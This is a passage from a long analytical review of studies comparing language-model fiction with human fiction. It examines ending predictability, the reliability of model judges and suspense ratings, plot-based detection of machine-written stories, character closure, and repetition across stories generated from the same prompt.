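The groups also differ in genre and in how the stories were commissioned. The models wrote from EQ-Bench prompts that specify a genre, characters and a setting, such as a noir romance at Coney Island in 1937, while the human writers did not use these prompts. Genre alone seems to matter little, as it explains less than 3 per cent of the variation among the *New Yorker* stories. In romance, where the two sets overlap, the magazine's 24 love stories averaged 0.746 and the models' 40 averaged 0.564. But a fair comparison would need people and models to write from the same prompts.

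Another possible bias is that Qwen may guess other language models' endings well simply because it would end the stories the same way. A human reader might find those endings less obvious. Underwood (2024), in *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, compared one reader's predictions with a model's at 51 points in two unfamiliar novels. The reader tended to go wrong where the model did, with a correlation of 0.41. This suggests that a model's errors are a rough guide to a reader's, but the comparison covered only human fiction.

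Bissell et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, collected human readers' rankings of 120 endings to 30 mysteries. The readers still found the endings by people more surprising than those by models, although the models had made significant progress.

### Why model judges miss the problem

EQ-Bench ranks the same stories differently. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reads a whole story and marks it on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity, which combine into a score out of 100. The ten models' stories averaged 81.9 and *The New Yorker*'s averaged 78.6. The models' lead is about the size of the margin of error on the magazine's score, but even a tie would be remarkable for stories written in one go.

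Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that these stories match professional fiction, and conclude that the rubric misses something important. None of its criteria measures tension directly. Eight measure related qualities, including how engaging and how unsurprising a story is, but the models also outscore *The New Yorker* on those eight, 80.8 to 78.4.

This argument assumes that *New Yorker* stories are better. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that the fact that 100-Endings ranks them first is not independent proof that the measure works. The case against EQ-Bench is stronger because other researchers have found that model judges of fiction are unreliable.

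*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a model rate human and model stories on eleven aspects of creativity. People found the two sets largely indistinguishable. The model judge strongly favoured the models' stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several aspects, including originality. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the judge erred in the opposite direction. It accepted only 3 of 300 plots as original, missing 147 of the 150 it should have accepted, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.159) with those of human reviewers. Judges that give nearly every story the same verdict are useless for telling stories apart. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a better result, from a test on 200 stories in which model judges reached fair to moderate agreement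 with people.

Adding suspense to the rubric may not help much, since models also have trouble rating it. In *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated four psychology experiments with language models in place of the human participants. The texts included passages from a James Bond novel and a story about a boy awaiting a liver transplant. In the three experiments with longer stories, the researchers gave the models one segment at a time and asked for a suspense rating after each.

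The models could usually tell whether a passage was suspenseful. On average, they agreed with people on high or low suspense for 69 to 81 per cent of segments in those three experiments. They agreed every time on the Bond passages, but people had rated all of those as suspenseful, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored as well. The models were much worse at judging how much suspense there was and at spotting where rising suspense began to fall or the reverse. They also missed passages that are suspenseful only because of what came before, like the walk to the window in Brewer and Lichtenstein's sniper story.

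Matlin and colleagues then altered the texts in eleven ways, such as shuffling the sentences, swapping words until the text was nearly nonsense, or putting it into a simple cipher. Most of these changes moved the models' average rating by less than a point. The researchers take this as evidence that models do not follow a story as a human reader does. They expected people's ratings to fall but did not test this, and some of the changes, such as renaming the characters, may not reduce suspense. The models were also old, including Llama 2 and Qwen2. Still, a model whose rating barely changes when the sentences are out of order is unlikely to notice that a story gives away its ending too soon.

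100-Endings avoids this weakness because it asks a model only for predictions and a comparison, not for a rating of how tense a story is. It then calculates the no-rate by counting.

### Planning the story first

Sui and colleagues also tried to make the models' stories harder to guess. In their method, the model first reads or recalls a well-known story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", and lists seven main scenes, with the narrative technique in each and what made it memorable. It then adapts this list into a detailed plan for a new story. Finally, it writes the story from the plan, having been told to sustain the tension.

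| Model | Mean no-rate, without and with the plan | Late no-rate, without and with | Retention, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 → 0.749 | 0.137 → 0.340 | 15% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 → 0.697 | 0.185 → 0.296 | 16% → 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 → 0.740 | 0.329 → 0.443 | 36% → 44% |

All these gains are statistically significant except GPT-5.2's in mean no-rate. The judge's EQ-Bench scores did not change significantly. For Sonnet 4.6, the plan closed a little under half of the gap to *The New Yorker* in late no-rate.

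The famous story was unnecessary. When Sonnet 4.6 skipped the first step and planned from the prompt alone, its late no-rate was 0.398, not significantly different from the full method's 0.340. The benefit therefore comes from planning the scenes before writing them, much as GPT-4's film plots became more suspenseful when it planned their turning points. Some of the benefit may also come from length, if models write longer stories when they have a plan.

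One prompt asks for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a small Welsh bookshop. In Sonnet 4.6's unplanned version, the owner is cool towards him until about two thirds of the way through, when she invites him into the back room for tea. He confides in her, the attraction becomes plain, and the no-rate drops to 0.29 and flattens out. In the planned version, they part without acknowledging any attraction. The owner then notices a mistake in her ledger and "sat with the mistake for a moment before she fixed it". The no-rate stays above 0.85 for the first 85 per cent of the story.

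### Unpredictable is not the same as suspenseful

The ledger is hard to predict, but few readers will have felt much suspense about it. Suppose a story comes down to whether a climber's rope will hold. If half the guesses say that it holds and half that it breaks, about half will be right, and the no-rate will be near 0.5. A story that could end with any of twenty equally likely small incidents would have a no-rate of about 0.95. The second story therefore scores higher, though most people would feel more suspense in the first. An unexpected twist creates a similar problem. If all 100 guesses name the same wrong murderer, the no-rate is 1, although the guesses show no uncertainty.

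Making an outcome easier to foresee can increase suspense. *Creating Suspenseful Stories* (2024) showed pairs of stories to 90 people. In each pair, only one version had clues that the hero was about to fail. Readers rated the version with clues more suspenseful in 57.9 per cent of answers, less suspenseful in 10.9 per cent, and equally suspenseful in the rest. The clues presumably made readers dread the hero's failure.

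The no-rate doesn't measure how much the reader cares. Ely and colleagues say that their model describes people who already have an interest in the outcome, and that there is little room for suspense without one. Sui and colleagues likewise call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for tension, and accept that a story can be unpredictable because it is incoherent. Unpredictability may not even be necessary, since some film fans feel suspense at movies they have seen before.

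### Whether readers agree with the measure

To check 100-Endings against human readers, Sui and colleagues had five humanities scholars rate six stories by language models from 1 to 5 for how well they kept up narrative tension. Stories with a higher no-rate tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.657, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.156). With only six stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The story with the highest no-rate, 0.865, got an average rating of 2.6, only slightly above the 2.4 for the story with the lowest, 0.449.

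The instructions also made agreement more likely. They told readers to ask whether a story had kept them uncertain about how it would end, and said that tension here was "not *suspense* in the thriller sense". The ratings are therefore closer to human estimates of unpredictability than to reports of feeling suspense. They also cannot confirm the gap between *The New Yorker* and the models, because the set contained no human fiction.

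In a second check, three of the scholars made the same yes-or-no decisions as the judge model on 600 guesses from those stories. Pairs of scholars agreed 70.5 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with individual scholars 62.9 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.395 and 0.257, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a short prediction matches up to 2,000 words of story is evidently hard for people too. But in the last third of the stories, where the late no-rate comes from, the scholars agreed with one another more closely (0.495), while the judge did poorly even on guesses where two scholars had given the same answer (0.271).

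Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The scholars had to be strict and accept a guess only if its main event occurred. The judge's prompt is lenient and lets it accept a guess if similar events unfold "or the emotional arc matches", although the paper describes the judge as strict. The errors fit this difference. Where two scholars agreed, the judge accepted 88 guesses that they rejected and rejected 46 that they accepted.

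The second check also raises a doubt about the planning method. In this sample, the judge's average no-rate was slightly higher for the planned stories than for the unplanned ones, at 0.690 against 0.670. When Sui and colleagues estimated the rates that the scholars' verdicts would have given, the order reversed, with 0.580 for the planned stories and 0.670 for the unplanned ones. One explanation they offer is that the judge reads predictions about planned stories too literally and rejects near matches that a person would accept. Six stories are too few to overturn the result from 32 prompts, but the gains from planning need a larger test with human readers.

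### Surprise in the next sentence

A story's ending can be hard to guess even when its individual sentences are predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), which has the same first author as the 100-Endings paper, examines this sentence-level predictability. Sui took stories from *The New Yorker* and Tell Me a Story, stopped before each sentence, and had a model write its own next sentence with as many tokens as the original. Sui then compared the two sentences by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token, averaged over the sentence. Less likely words have higher surprisal.

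Across 28 models, human authors' sentences had two to four times the surprisal of the models' own, but most of the difference arises because each model scored both its own sentence and the human one. A model's sentence is sampled from the same probabilities used to score it, so its words are bound to look likely. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much more surprising human prose is to anyone else. When Sui had a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, score the sentences of four models and the human originals, the human sentences had only 1.02 to 1.16 times the surprisal.

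A different measure held up better. Sui also calculated pointwise mutual information, which is how much more likely a sentence becomes when the scoring model is given the story so far than when it is given the sentence alone. It is high when a sentence follows closely from its context. With the separate scorer, the *New Yorker* sentences averaged 1.31 and those of the four models between 1.73 and 1.93, so the models' sentences followed more closely from the preceding text. When each model scored its own text, this gap was about a quarter wider for amateur fiction than for news and student essays, so the tendency seems to be stronger in stories.

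It is less clear whether more surprising sentences are better. Sui scored the quality of the passages with a model trained on experts' preferences. The scores rose with surprisal, but the correlations were only about 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, so surprisal explains around 1 per cent of the differences in these scores. Sui also acknowledges that measures of single tokens cannot capture the controlled release of information that creates suspense in a plot.

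The self-scored figures are more useful for comparing a base model with its post-trained version, because they show how narrowly each model's probabilities are concentrated. For base models, the human sentences had a little over twice the surprisal of the model's own. After post-training, the ratio for *The New Yorker* rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma-3-4B and from 2.2 to 3.3 for OLMo-3-7B. It hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-Small-24B, so turning a base model into an assistant does not have to narrow its probabilities.

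## Sixty thousand stories compared: plots, characters and endings

A low no-rate means an ending was easy to guess, but it doesn't show which plotting habits made it so. In the largest study of those habits, Russell and colleagues compared 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each, one sixth by published authors and the rest by five models. They built their system, StoryScope, to detect machine-written fiction. In 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, Jenna Russell explains that the group hoped to look beyond word choice and "separate human ideas from AI-generated ideas". She was also an intern at Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors.

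### From published stories to 304 questions

The human stories come from anthologies in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books, and include work by Stephen King, Joyce Carol Oates and Harlan Ellison. To get comparable stories from models, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each of 10,272 human stories and write a prompt that could have led to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals.

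One prompt is for a story about Dr Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist who examines burned remains for the Charlotte police. It includes a medical link between the victims and the name of the doctor involved. It also includes Brennan's character arc, in which the case challenges her "academic detachment" and changes how she sees the living and the dead.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5.1, to work out what to measure. It reduced 600 of the stories (six versions from each of 100 prompts) to outlines covering ten aspects of narrative, such as plot, setting and the order of events. It then compared the six outlines for each prompt and turned their differences into multiple-choice questions. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 304 questions remained. One question was how explicitly a story states its themes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another was whether the main character's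 choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Gemini 3 Flash read every story and answered the questions, producing nearly 19 million answers.

### Detecting a model from its plots

Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers for more than 50,000 stories and tested it on 8,262 others written from different prompts. The classifier consists of several hundred small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To see whether plots alone reveal a model's authorship, they removed 47 questions that depended on style.

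Using the remaining 257 questions, the classifier separated human stories from the models' with a macro-F1 of 93.2 per cent. The F1 score for human stories combines the share of stories labelled human that are human with the share of human stories that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for human and model stories. A classifier that always answered "model" would be right five times in six but would have a macro-F1 of only about 45 per cent.

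No single aspect of narrative accounts for this result. The score fell most, to 92.0 per cent, when the researchers dropped every question about individual characters. It stayed at 93.2 per cent when they compared human and model stories of similar length.

The researchers also tried four detectors that read the text directly. Binoculars, an existing tool they used without further training, scored only 55.9 per cent. The three they trained on these stories scored over 99 per cent, because models' wording is so recognisable. But wording is easy to change. In a further test, Gemini edited 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other typical faults. The plot-based classifier scored 95.5 per cent on the original versions and 93.9 on the edited ones, as would be expected, since the editing left the plots in place. The test did not show how accurate the classifier would be if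 a writer added a subplot or changed the ending.

### Explained themes and single-track plots

Thirty of the questions separated human stories from those of all five models especially well. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
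| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The story treats the main character as morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations or metaphors | 38% | 81% |
| Emotions appear mainly as named feelings | 29% | 8% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |

The models explain more than human authors do, and have the narrator state what the story meant, but they rarely name feelings. Where a human author may write that a character is afraid, a model tends to describe a tight chest and cold sweat. Writing teachers often tell students to show feelings instead of naming them, and the models follow this advice far more consistently than the published authors do.

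The models' plots are also more linear. On five-point scales, their stories scored lower than human stories for jumps in time (2.12 against 2.40) and higher for an unbroken chain of cause and effect (4.20 against 3.92). These gaps are modest, and many human stories share the habits in the table. More than half of the human stories have no subplots, and about half have a narrator who comments on the theme.

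The table also exaggerates how different the stories are overall. GPT-5.1 proposed the questions because they distinguished the sources, and the researchers then picked the thirty with large, consistent gaps. Testing on new stories shows that the differences are real, but questions chosen by someone who had never seen a model's story would probably produce smaller gaps.

The prompts are a bigger problem. The human authors started with their own ideas, whereas the models started with a summary, averaging about 84 words, of someone else's finished story. Russell and colleagues told Gemini to convey the story's "essence / theme / style" in each prompt. Including the theme probably makes a model more likely to state it. A short summary also tends to leave out subplots, and nothing in it prompts the model to invent new ones. Human writers might do the same with these prompts, but nobody has tested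 this. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, re-analysed the models' stories but left out the human ones because the prompts were derived from them.

The prompts are less likely to explain the gap in bodily emotions, the largest in the table, because a summary would seldom mention such emotions.

The age of some of the human stories may matter too. The collection includes "The Legend of Sleepy Hollow" and other old stories, from a time when narrators addressed the reader more freely. This could account for some of the gap in breaking the fourth wall. In Russell and colleagues' table of results, human stories average 0.67 on this measure and the models' stories 0.39, on a scale of several steps. They mistakenly describe these averages as 67 and 39 per cent of stories.

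### How reliable the labels are

All these comparisons depend on Gemini 3 Flash's answers, including those about its own stories. Russell and colleagues had two people answer 240 of the same questions about 12 stories. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the people averaged 0.84 with Gemini and scored 0.74 with each other. Gemini also gave much the same answers when it repeated the task.

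Sedaghat Payam found much less agreement on a larger set of stories. For 14 of the questions, Sedaghat Payam reviewed and corrected initial AI-assisted labels for 200 of the models' stories, without seeing Gemini's answers.

| Question | Same answer as Gemini |
|---|---|
| Is the narration in the first, second or third person? | 85.5% |
| Is there one clear climax? | 79.5% |
| How much does the story jump around in time? | 62.0% |
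| How fully does the ending close the story? | 34.5% |
| Does the main character initiate events or react to them? | 28.5% |
| How much information does the story withhold? | 27.6% |

Agreement was high where the answer is plain from the text and low where it takes judgement. These figures count a near miss on a scale as a disagreement, and one person's corrections of AI-assisted labels aren't definitive. Still, the figures show that two careful readings of a story can differ a good deal on whether its ending is tidy. If Gemini's labels are off by the same amount for human and model stories, the gap between the two remains. But Sedaghat Payam relabelled no human stories, so we don't know whether the errors are equal.

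The labels also affect how similar the models seem to one another. Using 40 prompts, Sedaghat Payam measured how much closer two models' stories were when they came from the same prompt than from two similar prompts. They were 38 per cent closer on average with Gemini's labels, but only 19 per cent closer with the corrected ones. We should expect some of this closeness from any writers who share a prompt.

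Poor labels may also explain why StoryScope's questions about withheld information, surprise and disclosure were among the weakest at telling human stories from the models'. The classifier did slightly better without them (93.5 per cent). This is surprising because, when Sui and colleagues had a model guess endings, those of stories in *The New Yorker* stayed uncertain far longer than those of the models' stories. The anthologies may contain less suspense than the magazine, but it seems more likely that Gemini labelled these features badly, since agreement on withheld information was low and other models have been poor at rating suspense.

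### How far apart the stories are

Russell and colleagues also treated each story's answers as coordinates, so that stories with similar answers lie close together. They then located the centre of the human stories and the centre of each model's stories. On average, the human centre was 6.6 units from a model's centre, while the centres of two models were 4.3 units apart. The researchers conclude that the models cluster in a region of their own.

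The separation between the groups is modest. The closest model to the human centre was 6.2 units from it, only slightly more than the 6.0 units between the two most different models. Individual stories differ much more than the groups do. A typical human story was 33.2 units from the human centre, and a typical model story was 27.4 units from its own model's centre. The classifier can still separate the groups because it combines many small differences.

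Those last two figures concern sameness across stories. The human stories were about a fifth more spread out than a typical model's, although this compares many authors with a single model.

Russell and colleagues then gave each story a rarity score, the average distance to its 25 nearest neighbours. Human stories had a mean rarity percentile of 0.71, against 0.49 for the models' stories. Among the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the rarest 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance.

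This is weaker evidence of human originality than it looks. The researchers looked for neighbours in a pool with five model stories for every human one. If human and model stories were equally varied but somewhat different from each other, human stories would still have fewer close neighbours and seem rarer. A pool with equal numbers of both would give a fairer score. Models also produce rare stories. The rarest 1 per cent in the test contained 42 by people and 41 by models.

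### Differences between the models

The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the source of each story. Without the style questions, it reached a macro-F1 of 68.4 per cent, compared with 16.7 for guessing among the six sources. The table gives the F1 score for each source and the traits that distinguish each model's stories.

| Source | Average length | F1 score | Distinctive habits |
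|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 6,403 words | 0.89 | See the earlier comparison |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 words | 0.77 | Little escalation, an even voice, epilogues |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 words | 0.73 | Gossip as a plot device, narrators looking back over many years |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 words | 0.60 | Bleak settings, tidy endings, long aftermaths |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 words | 0.57 | Important background given early |
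| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 words | 0.55 | Few, though it often opens in the middle of the action |

Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those of any other source, including the human authors. This fits the test of predictable endings, in which Sui and colleagues tried three models both with and without a plan. Without a plan, Sonnet 4.6's stories were the easiest of the three to guess near the end. Gemini's stories have long aftermaths, as GPT-4's film plots do, though Gemini's settings are usually grim. GPT-5.4 wrote about groups of characters about as much as the human authors did, and tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous. It also subverted readers' expectations in 41 per cent of its stories, compared with 27 to 36 per cent for the other models.

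The classifier most often confused Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi with one another. Russell and colleagues attribute this to similar storytelling, but length may have contributed. All three wrote stories about half as long as the prompts requested, and shorter stories have less room for distinctive features.

These descriptions may also change with the analysis. In an earlier version of the paper's abstract, which 404 Media quotes, GPT's characteristic habit is dream sequences, but in the current version it is gossip.

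### Characters whose stories are finished

A second comparison from 2026, *CASPER in the Machine*, concerns only main characters. Researchers from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and two other universities took eight pairs of opposites from Baruch Hochman's 1985 book *Character in Literature*, such as complex and simple, or transparent and opaque. A character is "closed" if the story settles every question about them and "open" if it does not. In the researchers' example from the Harry Potter novels, Fred Weasley is closed because he dies and leaves no major questions behind, while Draco Malfoy is open because he gives up his childhood villainy but his future stays unclear.

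The human stories were 200 recent posts from r/shortstories, a Reddit forum for amateur writers. Llama-3.3-70B inferred a prompt from each, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts. These models were small or fairly old, and included GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Mistral and Phi. Llama-3.3-70B then labelled the main characters in both sets of stories.

For seven of the eight pairs, the majority label was the same for the human writers' main characters as for the models'. Most characters in both groups were complex, coherent and easy to read. On the eighth pair, closure, most of the human writers' characters were open and most of the models' were closed. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story and to resemble stock types. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, except that the smaller ones used stock types somewhat more often.

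News coverage went further. In the headline of *Why AI fiction still feels flat* (2026), Tech Xplore said that the models' characters lack "mystery and complexity". The closed endings give some support to the claim about mystery, but the majority labels show no lack of complexity. The complexity labels were also poor. On 100 hand-labelled stories, Llama's macro-F1 was 62 per cent for complexity, compared with 75 for closure and 84 for whether a character changes.

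The finding about closure therefore rests on one of the better labels, and it agrees with StoryScope's finding of tidy plots, which comes from different models and different human stories. But it has the same weakness of relying on prompts inferred from finished stories. The researchers also asked each model for "a complete short story", which encourages an ending that resolves the plot. The people posting on Reddit had no such instruction, and some may have posted the start of something longer.

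The researchers also conclude that Phi models write the most diverse characters and Llama models the least. They base this on how much the results differed between larger and smaller models in the same family. That difference is weak evidence of variety, because two Phi models could differ from each other while each kept writing the same kind of character.

In science fiction and fantasy, 59 per cent of the models' main characters had closed endings and the rest had open ones. When the researchers ran the same prompts repeatedly, only 3 per cent of the prompts produced stories with the same closure label every time, the lowest figure for any of the eight pairs. Some of that variation is probably labelling error, since Llama disagreed with the hand labels for closure on 22 per cent of the test stories. Still, a user who gets a closed ending may well get a more open one by running the prompt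 again.

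## Same prompt, same plot: measuring repetition across stories

A model given the same prompt again may end the story differently, but it is likely to repeat much of the plot. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!" without its ending and had it write 100 continuations. In the original, a man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in some others he walks the man to the station. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark.

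Counting repeated words would detect the recurring bakery, but it could miss a policeman showing a man the way, because that event can be described in many ways. Xu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of repeated events, the Sui Generis score, from the Latin for "of its own kind".

### How the score works

The researchers first cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At the end of each segment, they have a model write 20 new continuations from that point. To score a segment, GPT-4 reads the continuations that start before it and decides whether each one contains a similar event, ignoring names and small details. The share that do is the echo rate at that starting point. The score combines the echo rates from all the earlier starting points:

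score = weighted average of −ln(echo rate)

The weights are 0.9 for the first starting point, 0.9² for the second, 0.9³ for the third and so on, so echoes from early starting points count most. If an event recurs when the model is given only the first few lines, the model is probably prone to generating it.

Suppose the fourth segment of a story has a policeman walking a lost man to the station, and the counts are as follows.

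| Continuations start after | Containing a similar event | Echo rate | −ln(echo rate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Segment 2 | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| Segment 3 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The weighted average is about 1.5. An event that appeared in every continuation would score 0, and one that appeared in one of 20 continuations at every starting point would score 3.00. If an event never appears, the logarithm is infinite, so the program needs a ceiling. The highest score in the published example is 13.82, the natural logarithm of a million, which suggests that the program replaces a frequency of zero with one in a million.

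In that example, a story from r/WritingPrompts, someone slips a note that says "DUCK!" under a door at night. The neighbours who gather in the corridor have all received the same note. Their chatter scores 3.00, and the segment in which the last door opens and a woman holds up a note that says "Goose" scores 13.82.

The ceiling strongly affects the results. The score rises by 3 points when echoes drop from every continuation to one in 20, but by almost 11 when they drop from one in 20 to none. A story's average score therefore depends mostly on the share of its events that have no echo in any of the 20 continuations.

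### Human stories compared with GPT-4's and Llama's

Xu and colleagues scored 50 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023, and stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote from the same prompts or opening sentences. The human stories scored significantly higher in every comparison. They scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's stories, so their share of checks that found no echo was very roughly 50 percentage points higher. Rewording the instructions to GPT-4 in 20 ways barely changed its scores.

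An event that never appears in 20 continuations may well appear in 100. The researchers encountered this problem when they tried using the score to improve a story. GPT-4 wrote the story piece by piece, and at each step a program kept the most unusual of 100 candidates. When they used 20 continuations per starting point, the story's score matched those of human stories. With 100, it scored 3.8, while the human story from the same prompt scored about 10.2. They tested only one story this way, and it took 2,000 times as many calls to the model as writing one normally.

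The score also matches readers' sense of surprise to some extent. Four people read nine of Llama 3's stories, 159 segments in all, and rated how surprising each segment was from 1 to 3. Higher-scoring segments tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.55). Each reader's ratings correlated only 0.38 to 0.49 with the average of the other three, so the score predicted the readers' average at least as well as another reader did. The agreement was clearest for the highest and lowest scores, while readers found most segments in between mildly surprising. They rated no human stories, so this doesn't show that people find human plots more surprising than Llama's.

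A more basic limit of the comparison with human writing is that models wrote all the continuations. The score therefore shows how often a model repeats an event from a human story, not how often other people would. If every Reddit user had ended the duck story with "Goose", that ending would still get the top score if the model never generated it. In *Echoes in GenAI generations*, Jojic, one of the researchers, accurately describes human writing as "in the tails" of what models generate. To find out whether people vary more among themselves than models do, we need several human stories from the same prompt.

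### Which of two stories is closer?

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, by Thennal D K and Hans Ole Hatzel, makes that comparison. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two stories had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, to make copying unlikely. Ten models then each wrote two stories for every prompt. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

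People find it hard to say how similar two stories are on a scale of 1 to 10. It is easier to read a reference story and two others, and to choose which of the two is closer to it. Thennal and Hatzel call such a set a triplet. Their instructions told annotators to compare themes, events and outcomes, and to ignore style, setting, names and length. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 triplets, and they made the same choice 86 per cent of the time. These are the results for the triplets that pitted a human story against a model's:

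| Reference story by | Choice between | Triplets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A person and a different model | 28 | 91.1% chose the different model |
| A model | A person and the same model | 7 | 100% chose the same model |
| A person | Another person and a model | 11 | 72.7% chose the model |

The 91.1 per cent is 51 of 56 individual judgements. That is a small sample for such a broad claim, but the preference is strong.

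To cover all ten models, the researchers automated the choice. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome. Another model turned these summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Choosing the closer embedding matched the annotators' choice 82 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

This let the researchers compare 53,240 triplets and calculate a self-similarity rate for each model. When the reference and one of the candidates come from the same model, the rate is how often that candidate is closer to the reference than a story from elsewhere. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that a model's second story is no closer to its first than other stories are. Most of the larger models had rates between 80 and 90 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 73.9 per cent. The rate for people was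 30.8 per cent. When the reference was a model's story, a human story was the closer candidate only 9.2 to 16.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

A shared prompt does not explain all of this similarity. In a further test, the three stories in each triplet came from different prompts, and GPT-5 judged them directly. It chose the human story over a model's story up to 31.9 per cent of the time, more often than when the stories shared a prompt, but models' stories were still closer to one another than to human ones.

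### A story near the middle

The human figure of 30.8 per cent seems odd because it means that a model's story is usually closer to a human story than a second human story is. Thennal and Hatzel attribute this to the models converging on a "mean" narrative, a generic treatment of the prompt that shares something with most human versions.

If we treat the human stories as points scattered independently around a centre, the average squared distance between two of them is twice the average squared distance from one of them to the centre. A story at the centre will therefore usually be closer to any given human story than another human story is, even though no person wrote anything like it. For example, Kafka's lost man could meet a policeman who arrests him, one who is lost himself, or one who tells him to give up. A policeman who politely gives directions has something in common with all three.

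The human self-similarity rate also depended on which models' stories were the alternatives. In a second analysis, GPT-5 judged the triplets directly, and the researchers kept only its most confident choices. The human rate was 6.8 per cent against the four largest models, 21.6 per cent against mid-sized open models and 50.0 per cent against the small OLMo checkpoints. They conclude that greater scale and more post-training push models towards the generic story. But the groups also differ in their developers and training data, so this comparison can't show that scale is the cause. Keeping only the confident choices probably makes the percentages more extreme because it leaves out the harder cases, but the overall pattern was the same without the filter.

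The researchers say OLMo's stories are distinctly different from human ones. A rate of 50 per cent is weaker evidence of that than it sounds, because it means an OLMo story is as close to a human story as another human story is. The OLMo stories may be about as far from the centre as a typical human story, but all in roughly the same direction.

The OLMo checkpoints suggest that stories became less varied after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT checkpoint had a self-similarity of 62.6 per cent, the lowest of the ten. After DPO and then reinforcement learning, the stories were more alike, both within each checkpoint and between the two. How much variety SFT itself removed is unknown, because the researchers left out the base model, which wrote incoherent stories and ignored the word limit.

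### Asking for something different

Thennal and Hatzel tested whether showing models earlier stories reduces repetition. The models in each group took turns, and each was given all the stories so far, including those by the other models, and asked to make the next one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to one another, but in most cases they were still more similar to each other than to other models' stories. The models' stories also remained much closer to one another than to human ones.

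A triplet test may understate the effect of this request, because it records which of two stories is closer to a third but not by how much. If the request doubled the distance between all the models' stories and they were still closer to one another than to the human ones, the results would hardly change, but a user who wants five different bedtime stories might find the request quite useful. The researchers did not test verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for several answers and their probabilities at once.

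Raising the temperature, the other simple remedy, made an appreciable difference only for the SFT checkpoint. The test stopped at 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so it shows that a low temperature makes the SFT checkpoint repeat itself. It doesn't show that a higher temperature would make a finished assistant's stories varied. Even at 1.0, the SFT checkpoint's stories were rarely closer to a human story than to another model's.

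### One model against many authors

The human stories come from many users of a Reddit forum, who have different lives and tastes, whereas the model is in effect a single author writing from the same prompt again and again. A person who did that would probably repeat themselves too. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Thennal and Hatzel asked one person to write several stories from the same prompt, so their results don't show that a model has a narrower imagination than an individual writer.

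Comparing many stories by one model with stories by many people is fair if the question is what happens when many people use the same model. If 200 students all ask the same chatbot for a story, their teacher reads 200 stories by one author instead of one story by each of 200 authors. Any single student would also be repetitive over 200 attempts, but that doesn't affect the teacher, who reads only one story from each student.

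Research outside fiction suggests that one model could not stand in for many authors, however often it ran. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5 mini repeatedly answered survey questions in the role of a described person. Its answers for one description varied only about 12 per cent as much as real people's answers did after allowing for what the description could predict. The figure ranged from 4.5 per cent for questions about life satisfaction to 31.5 per cent for questions about loyalty towards leaders. Averaging more runs would give a steadier estimate of the model's usual answer, but would not recover the missing differences between people.

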